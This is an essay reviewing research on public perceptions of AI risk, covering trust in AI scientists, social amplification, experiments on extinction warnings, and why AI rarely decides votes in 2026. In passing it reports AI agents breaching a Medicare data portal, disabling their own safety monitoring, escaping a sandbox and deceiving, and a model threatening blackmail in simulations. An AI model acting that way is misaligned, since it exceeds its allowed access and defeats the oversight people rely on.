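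*Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, cites growing evidence that people often see AI as both very risky and very beneficial. In the United States, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5 percent of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it will have valuable ones. At least 21 percent must have agreed with both. A single feeling about AI can't easily produce both answers, so the affect heuristic probably explains only part of how people judge AI's risks.

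### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

People who can't check a claim can still judge the person making it. They may ask whether the speaker is competent and honest and shares their goals. This is often reasonable, and most people choose a surgeon in much the same way. But it means opinions about AI risk depend heavily on opinions about the people who build and study AI.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares what Americans think of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Members of a national probability panel answered questions about climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people) and about the other two groups in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). They rated each group from 1 to 5 on 13 items covering credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to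 society. The table shows five of the items, scored so that a higher number is more favourable.

| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

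Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating of AI scientists mainly to the belief that their work causes unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored lowest in both years. The individual items suggest that distrust matters about as much. AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 0.59 points on trustworthiness, their widest gap, and by 0.52 on unintended consequences. The two gaps with climate scientists were almost identical.

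The difference between ratings of competence and trustworthiness is 0.68 points for AI scientists, compared with 0.35 for scientists in general and 0.21 for climate scientists. Americans apparently consider AI scientists fairly competent but less trustworthy. If so, evidence that AI is becoming more capable could increase worry, because it would confirm that these scientists are competent without giving people more reason to trust them.

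Political ideology explained only 2 percent of the variation in views of AI scientists in early 2025, compared with 31 percent for climate scientists. The gap between liberals and conservatives on a five-point scale was 0.28 for AI scientists and 1.32 for climate scientists. Media habits and ideology together explained 7 percent of the variation for AI scientists and 49 percent for climate scientists. People did not seem to take their view of AI scientists from a party or a favourite news channel. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says that AI has not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

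The public's views of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI. Walter and colleagues take this as evidence that the distrust is more than a passing panic about a new technology. But one year is a short test, and AI changed so much in that time that it may have stayed just as unfamiliar to people.

People trust the heads of AI companies even less. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 45 percent of Americans did not trust them at all, 29 percent trusted them "not so much", and only 3 percent trusted them a lot. An AI company is therefore unlikely to reassure many people by saying its system is safe, even if it has good evidence.

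### Fiction and personal use

People told stories about dangerous machines long before such machines existed. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is about artificial workers who rebel and wipe out humanity. Such stories give people a ready image of something they have never seen, and that image can evoke feelings. In the British survey that Brauner and colleagues describe, about half of the participants could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. The survey also presented four hopeful and four frightening narratives that are common about AI, and participants thought the benefits outweighed the concerns for only two of the eight.

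This shows that people know the stories, but not that the stories made them afraid. Anxious people may be more drawn to frightening films, and "robot" may just be the first word that comes to mind. News coverage isn't a simple explanation either. According to Brauner and colleagues, one analysis of three decades of *New York Times* articles found more positive than negative coverage of AI, while another study found that headlines in major newspapers became more negative after ChatGPT's release.

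Knowing about AI and using it seem to affect people's opinions of it differently. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Other studies that Brauner and colleagues review link knowledge of AI to more favourable attitudes. The findings may conflict because researchers count different things as knowledge, such as knowing how to write a good prompt or knowing how often a model invents facts.

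Almost all of this evidence is correlational. People who have used ChatGPT may recognise its benefits because they used it, but people who already like AI may be more likely to try it. How much people tend to worry in general could also influence both use and opinion. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* notes that people who find one technological hazard threatening tend to feel the same about others. If using AI reliably made people trust its makers, Walter and colleagues' ratings should have risen as use spread, but they hardly did. A better test would give a random half of a group free access to an AI system for several months and then compare the two halves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) names two distortions that lead people to worry too little: they avoid thinking about death, and they underestimate exponential growth.

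### The social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) looked beyond individual judgement and tried to explain why some events that experts consider minor cause enormous public reactions. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power worldwide.

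Kasperson and colleagues compared society to a stereo receiver, which can make a signal louder or quieter. Someone reports an event, such as an accident or a discovery, and the report passes through what they call stations: scientists, public agencies, the news media, activists, and people's own friends and colleagues. Each station passes on only part of what it receives, interprets it, and may add a moral or a symbol, such as "big business". The same statement is more credible from an independent scientist than from an industry's press office. People then decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it, and their reactions affect sales, laws, insurance costs and even other technologies.

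The signal can also become weaker. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon (a radioactive gas that collects in houses) as well-documented dangers that attracted little public interest at the time. They reject the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts, so "amplification" does not imply that the public is exaggerating. A strong public reaction may even correct a technical assessment that was too narrow, for example one that counted deaths but ignored the loss of confidence in institutions.

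*Social amplification of risk* examined 128 hazard events and concluded that the social processes that amplify risk substantially shape an event's social and economic effects. It also found that amplification was systematically related to characteristics of the risks and the events.

### Autumn 2026

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The resignation harmed nobody and revealed no accident, but the warning carried weight because it came from an insider who had given up a job at one of the companies concerned. The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade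 above 10 percent while judging current models to be low-risk. Repeating only the percentage would have amplified the warning, while repeating only his judgement of current models would have weakened it.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 real cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one June case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". As at Three Mile Island, the political consequences were larger than the immediate damage. The delay in disclosure also delayed any public reaction, because people first heard of the June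 incident months later.

Quinnipiac introduced its September results as "following recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and its headline that 73 percent were concerned about human survival became news itself. Several other pollsters asked about AI that month. A cluster of polls like this shows that editors and pollsters thought the subject important, but it can easily be mistaken for a change in public opinion.

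In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was two points lower in September than in March. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points, so opinion may have shifted slightly in either direction, but a large shift is unlikely.

This result doesn't fit well with a simple version of the affect heuristic. If the warnings made people feel worse about AI in general, more of them should also have expected harm in daily life, just as the Oregon students changed their view of nuclear power's benefits after reading about its risks. Perhaps the feeling didn't spread that far because people saw rogue agents as separate from their own use of chatbots. The question may also be too coarse to detect a change, since someone who was mildly negative in March and alarmed by September would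 have given the same answer both times. Some of the news also came too late to affect the poll. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI waited until 20 October to describe agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

The social amplification framework fits this result too easily, because it would also have fit a jump in the share to 65 percent. Researchers could attribute a jump to society amplifying the warnings, and the lack of one to other stations weakening them. Kasperson and colleagues described their work as a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict public reactions. It is useful for working out where a warning gained or lost force, but the polls of autumn 2026 can't confirm it. To find out whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, a pollster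 would have had to ask the same people about rogue agents and human survival before September and again afterwards.

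## What happens when people are shown warnings

Unlike the polls of autumn 2026, survey experiments can show whether a warning changes people's minds. Researchers show a warning to one randomly chosen group, show other groups something different or nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because people are assigned to groups at random, a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from what they were shown.

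Several teams have run experiments of this kind on AI, and others have surveyed the same people before and after a warning. Most found that warnings of catastrophe make people somewhat more worried. People new to the subject seem to change most. Researchers know much less about whether the worry lasts or leads anyone to act.

### Extinction stories and concern about present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say that these warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing, and some add that AI companies want them to. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the warnings do distract people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. 1,500 of the participants lived in Britain and the rest in the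 United States.

Some participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would not vary between groups. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

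The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point and nobody else moving. The same headlines also raised the ratings for present harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could be due to chance. The affect heuristic would predict a rise, since people who feel worse about AI should see more danger in it generally, whereas distraction would have lowered the ratings.

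One result went the other way in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop was probably due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they measured impact again in the third experiment, with 4,800 people, they found a rise of 0.11 that was indistinguishable from zero.

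*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took Hoes and Gilardi's study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes further than the evidence. The study measured what individuals thought after seeing a few headlines, and a person can worry about two things at once. Newspaper space, research money and a legislature's time are more limited. A parliamentary committee could still spend too much time on extinction even if every voter cared as much as before about biased hiring software.

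In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two, if they happened, about the same. Many people probably answered according to how serious the subject felt, because the ratings taken literally would mean people think a catastrophe for humanity matters about as much as misinformation or job loss. If so, the ratings are a poor guide to how people would weigh one harm against another.

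### Longer warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people much more to read than five headlines. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, as in "the model thinks", changes what people believe about it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that their method could detect a change, they added a "Doomsday" group, who read seven or eight pages of excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

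Hou and colleagues compared the answers that 97 Americans in this group, all of whom passed a reading test, gave before and after reading. The 718 people who read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems answered the same questions, which allows a second comparison. The table shows the average change on five-point scales.

| What people rated | Doomsday group | Four neutral groups |
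|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's impact on society is | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How well testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Opinions about AI's societal impact changed by less than half a point after the reading, but the evidence for that change is very strong. The researchers calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more probable if the reading changed opinions than if it did not. The readers hardly changed their minds about who is responsible when AI does harm, or about whether it will replace human workers.

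The last row shows that the Doomsday readers agreed less afterwards that humans could lose control. Agreement fell further in all four neutral groups, so the warning probably kept it higher than it would otherwise have been. The questions about control were different the second time, and harder to agree with. One statement beforehand was that AI can influence people's opinions, while one afterwards was that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Hou and colleagues looked only at the change within the Doomsday group, and they treat their result on this point as inconclusive.

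*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied the audience at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued for about 13 minutes that AI threatens human extinction. A moderator then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and afterward the audience asked questions.

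Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed most. Nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and their average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

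These figures are much weaker evidence than those from an experiment. Nobody was randomly assigned to a different talk, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the social pressure of having just listened to them. About half of the 180 attendees are missing from the comparison, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in a second form. Soares is also one of the study's two authors. The pattern by familiarity is uncertain too, because people reported their earlier knowledge only after the event, and someone who had just learned a lot may have decided that they had known little.

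People who already know the arguments probably have less to learn from hearing them again. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read articles on AI safety. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the reading caused the shift.

### Which messages people rank highest

Advocates usually want people to act on a danger as well as worry about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, examines which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. It finds that extinction messages perform badly. Its authors had no obvious motive to reach this result, since they take extinction seriously and want regulation to prevent it.

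On 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans from online panels. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one had to pick the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, a method called best–worst scaling.

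Suppose 100 people see the same four messages. The simplest score for a message is the number of "most" choices minus the number of "least" choices, divided by the number of times people saw it.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Fraud | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

Best–worst scaling can't show whether a message works better than no message, because it never compares the two. The scores must add up to zero, since every "most" comes with a "least", so some would be negative even if all four messages were excellent. Suppose that 10 of these people would sign a petition without reading anything, 30 would sign after reading only the jobs message, and 25 would sign after reading only the extinction message. The extinction message could still come last in the table, even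 though it more than doubled the number of signatures. It could also come last if it reduced the number to 5.

In the real survey, messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly, and most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the order of the individual messages should be fairly reliable. But each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what could be written about it, and one unpopular sentence about AI as a therapist pulled down the whole mental health average.

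Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their data support the narrower conclusion that an advocate who can use only one of these 18 messages should probably choose one about jobs or children. The ranking doesn't show whether adding extinction to a set of several messages would help or hurt.

Extinction ranked much higher in another poll, Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. People rated reasons not to develop advanced AI, and "replacement" and "extinction" were among the top ones. The institute campaigns on this issue, and its question was about a more powerful kind of AI. But both results can be right, because extinction may be a good reason not to build superhuman AI and still be a poor reason to call one's representative this week, especially for someone who thinks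 it unlikely.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak, all based on research into other subjects. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

According to terror management theory, people reminded of their own death defensively cling to what they already believe, and may play down or reject the message that reminded them. The researchers' own results don't fit this explanation well. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than those about extinction. Participants in focus groups on the children theme kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, which is also a very painful reminder of death.

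The Harvard event and the Doomsday texts don't show much defensiveness either, but they can't rule it out, because the audience had chosen to attend the lecture and Prolific had paid participants to read the texts. Outside a study, someone who finds death unbearable to think about can scroll past the headline. Such avoidance would reduce the number of people a warning reaches without making it less persuasive to those who read it.

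Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps multiplying. A quantity that doubles every year grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten years, but someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first year and expects it to keep adding 1 will predict 11. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who think this way find it unrealistic that AI could soon improve itself beyond human control. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why warnings about jobs ranked first. Fast progress in AI also makes mass unemployment more likely, so the same bias should weaken those warnings too.

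The third explanation is that people have no personal point of reference for extinction. People remember and engage with information more easily when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of other unfamiliar dangers, partly supports this. The researchers built a writing program that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story in which a distant policy problem disrupts their lives. The program suggests concrete details, and the participants add their own feelings and point of view.

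Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the program with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and with 894 on cyberattacks against satellites. One comparison group read a story by an expert, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Effects were measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.5 puts the average participant above roughly 69 percent of the comparison group. Writing about their own lives made the problem feel closer to people than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, the effects were 0.80 for science funding and 0.90 for satellites.

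Support for policies rose less reliably. For satellites it rose by 0.54 compared with the expert's story and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. For science funding the increases were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second could be due to chance. Nearly all of the effect on attitudes for science funding came from people who knew little about the subject. So a danger can come to feel personal without changing what people want the government to do. The experiments also don't separate the effect of making a problem personal from the effect of writing about it, because the comparison groups either read about a related subject or wrote about something else. A better test would have had some people write about the same cyberattack happening to a stranger.

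A warning apparently doesn't have to be about the reader, or about something that has already happened, to raise concern. It may be enough that the reader can picture someone suffering. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about one danger, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition, and rated their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than versions with statistics. The most compelling story described the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, and it was the only one about a hypothetical future. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, even people without children ranked the theme of children second.

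A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe an AI catastrophe will happen. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential harms as less likely than present ones, and a person can prefer a petition about the more likely danger without having a psychological bias. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups whose results fit this explanation. Conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its claims about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

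In August, the script replaced the three men with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says that dangers which had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real, but it gives no sample sizes or scores. The second script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the effect. Still, the result is some evidence that implausibility is the main obstacle, because a real event makes a catastrophe more believable but does not make death less frightening or exponential growth easier to grasp.

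### How long effects last and whether warnings backfire

The studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues, like the Harvard survey, measured opinions in a single session or on a single evening, so they can't show how many people still held their new opinion a month later. Someone who reads about AI hacking its way out of a laboratory may be alarmed for an hour and then stop thinking about it.

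Indirect evidence suggests that attention to warnings fades quickly. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low overall. The governments' AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine was in the news. Meanwhile, polls kept finding that around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, with no clear rise after three years of warnings. Perhaps each warning wore off, or perhaps most people never paid attention to any of them. Searches are also a better measure of curiosity than of belief, since people don't need to look up a danger they already believe in.

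A warning backfires if it leaves people less worried, or less willing to support precautions, than they would have been without it. None of the three studies found that warnings backfired on average for the danger they described. But the average can still rise when some people become less worried, for example if 30 people in 100 become more worried and 10 become less worried. Only the Harvard survey reports how individuals' answers changed, and 7 percent of its participants lowered their estimate. That is a small share, since some people give a different answer whenever they are asked the same question twice.

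A warning can fail to convince people without backfiring. The conservatives in Engagious's July groups were unmoved by the warnings from company heads but still supported the proposed regulations, as did other participants who weren't worried about catastrophe.

Readers of the Doomsday texts lost confidence that testing can make AI safe. That may be a setback for people who warn about AI, because mandatory testing is one of the main policies they want. Someone who concludes that tests don't work might demand something stronger, such as a halt to development, or might decide that nothing can be done. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about policy, so their results leave both possibilities open.

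### Blunt warnings or concrete harms

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how openly to say so. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that they should say what they believe, plainly and often. He says listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful too. He also thinks a mild proposal undermines a grave warning, because people will wonder why a speaker who says everyone might die is asking only for annual reports.

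Soares's main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. The governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thought the bill had failed to communicate the danger. He pointed to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who discussed regulation in terms of competing with China or protecting established companies, as if AI were an ordinary industry. He concedes that he and his friend each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

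Soares's newer evidence is the advance praise for his book. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. He acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since famous strangers mostly ignored his emails, most elected officials declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt warning, but not that a milder book would have won fewer endorsements or that the public would react in the same way.

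Some readers of the essay agreed with speaking plainly but objected to presenting the danger as obvious. One replied that listeners who don't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots. Soares answered that he means stating the central concern directly, which people can do while being polite and acknowledging disagreement. He also advises speakers to mention the Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and leading researchers who share the concern. Engagious's results suggest caution about citing the company heads, at least with conservative audiences.

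Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to begin with harms that people already recognise, arguing that laws prompted by those harms could also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They cite environmental policy as a precedent because it grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They admit that lawmakers might go no further than age limits for chatbots, and that opponents could dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic. Soares would add that a campaign looks "fishy" if it isn't about what its organisers really fear.

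The two strategies partly target different audiences. Soares is writing mainly for people who talk to officials, while Trippenbach and colleagues are trying to build a public movement. A campaign can also combine the strategies. The script that worked best for Engagious began with jobs, children and privacy, then turned to the Hugging Face incident before describing catastrophe and proposing specific laws.

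An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of five texts: a blunt extinction warning, a text about harm to jobs or children, a text that moves from one to the other, a cautious text that mentions catastrophe only as a remote possibility, or an unrelated article. The four texts about AI would have the same length, author and closing request. The researchers would ask about worry, count how many people signed a petition or wrote to a representative, and question everyone again after one month and three. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 13 percent in the share who sign, they would need about 1,800 people per group, or 9,000 in all. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, although the new study would need extra people to allow for dropouts before the later interviews.

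The most informative result would be the level of support for broad measures, such as government power to stop the training of a dangerous system. If the text about jobs or children raised that support as much as the blunt warning did, Trippenbach and colleagues would be right that concern about everyday harms can carry over to catastrophic ones. If it raised support only for retraining schemes and age limits, Soares would have the better case. A survey of voters would still be weak evidence of how the officials he has in mind would respond. To test his advice on them, researchers could give randomly chosen legislative offices either a blunt briefing or a cautious one and record which offices asked for a second meeting.

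## Why widespread worry rarely decides votes

Most American voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity still don't treat it as a main political concern. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026). Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI that high.

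These figures imply that about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues, which is roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among the 73 percent of voters who did not expect extinction, about 5 percent ranked AI that high, making up the other 4 percent of all voters. Rounding makes both shares uncertain, but voters who thought AI would probably end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to make it a priority. The headline's "don't care" still goes too far, because a voter can care a great deal about AI and rank two other issues above it.

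### How pollsters measure priority

An issue's salience is how high people rank it among the issues that matter to them. Pollsters measure it in several ways, and their 2026 results for AI and for data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, ranged from 1 percent to more than half. The summer figures in the table come from Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and Pew's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the October surveys by AP-NORC and Gallup, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) covers NBC News' October poll and the exit polls. The last row comes from a post-election survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, which its founder described in *AI barely drove votes.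 Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

| Survey in 2026 | Question | AI or data centres | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest issue facing the country | AI 1% | Cost of living 29% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest or second biggest issue | AI 4% | Cost of living 46% |
| Pew, July | What candidates should talk about, in people's own words | AI below 4% | Economy 29% |
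| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | Data centres 3% | – |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues, several answers allowed | AI 35% | Economy 85% |
| Gallup, October | Extremely important to vote | Data centres 30% | Iran 47% |
| Exit polls, November | Crucial or major factor in vote | Data centres over 50% | – |
| Cygnal, November | What drove the vote | AI 1% | – |

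The same voters could have given all these answers, since someone who cares about ten issues can call data centres a major factor and still base their vote on grocery prices. The low figures are the better guide to what decides a vote, but politicians can use the high ones to estimate how many people they might annoy by taking the unpopular side.

None of these pollsters published results for the same question from both before and after the warnings of September 2026, so the effect of those warnings on salience is hard to measure. The share of people who put AI first probably did not rise much, since it was 1 percent in June and 1 percent again in Cygnal's survey after the election. The share naming data centres had risen over a longer period. Reason points out that nobody would have named them as the top issue in 2024, so even 3 percent was new.

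### Why expecting disaster doesn't make it a priority

Many people may not hold firm opinions about extinction, since someone who has never thought about the question can still answer it in seconds. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, said that public opinion on AI was forming "in real time" and that nothing about it was stable. That could explain why people who expected extinction ranked AI about as low as everyone else did. But a person who firmly expected extinction in a hundred years might rank it just as low. A pollster could distinguish between these explanations by asking people how sure they were and when they expected extinction, then interviewing them again a month later.

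Jain's preferred explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in his poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain also cites *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion. Overturning it was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the court did it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worries that only a crisis would raise the salience of AI in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because abortion already had large campaign organisations that could turn anger into votes. Still, climate change also did poorly in the Echelon poll, where 6 percent ranked the environment first or second, so slow or future dangers may generally carry less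 weight with voters.

People may also think they can do nothing. RealClearPolling describes a January Fox News survey in which only 36 percent were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a webinar that voters were angry because the world seemed to be "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Voters did act when they had a direct say. On 3 November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests related to data centres. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. This is suggestive, but such contests probably take place mostly where a fight has already begun, and voters can block a data centre much more easily than they can prevent extinction.

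Most voters put other issues ahead of AI. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues. The country was also at war with Iran. In Pew's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), 44 percent of registered voters described their vote for Congress as a vote against President Trump. Competition from other issues must explain part of the single-digit results. It can't explain all of AI's low ranking, because AP-NORC let people name several issues and AI still came far behind health care (69 percent) and the Iran war (64 percent).

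Even a voter who cares about AI can choose between candidates on the issue only if they disagree about it. In July, Daniller and colleagues found that 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 22 percent agreed with the Democrats and 23 percent with the Republicans. No more than 33 percent agreed with neither party on any of the other eleven issues. Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its rival on that issue, and by this standard neither party owned AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that the party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. A member's party predicted their position only on data centres.

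AI's low priority among voters may explain why no party is closely identified with the issue. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93 percent for the cost of living. Politicians with those expectations had little reason to take a distinctive position on AI, so voters had little to choose between.

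The best-supported explanations for why AI decides few votes are that other issues compete with it and that the parties don't differ on it. But both should lower AI's ranking for everyone, so they don't easily explain why people who expect extinction rank AI barely higher than people who don't. Loosely held opinions, distance and helplessness could each explain that, but The Argument's poll can't show which of them does.

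### Data centres, electricity bills and jobs

AI entered the 2026 campaign mainly through complaints about everyday life. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), support for building data centres across the country fell from 65 percent of voters in March 2025 to about 36 percent in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14 percent to 53 percent. So most of this change came months before the September warnings.

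People who oppose data centres may not be worried about AI itself. Change Research tested this by telling some voters that data centres power technologies such as AI, and others only that they store and process data. Opposition was 55 percent in the first group and 51 percent in the second. The small gap could mean that people mostly object to the buildings, or that they already associate data centres with AI.

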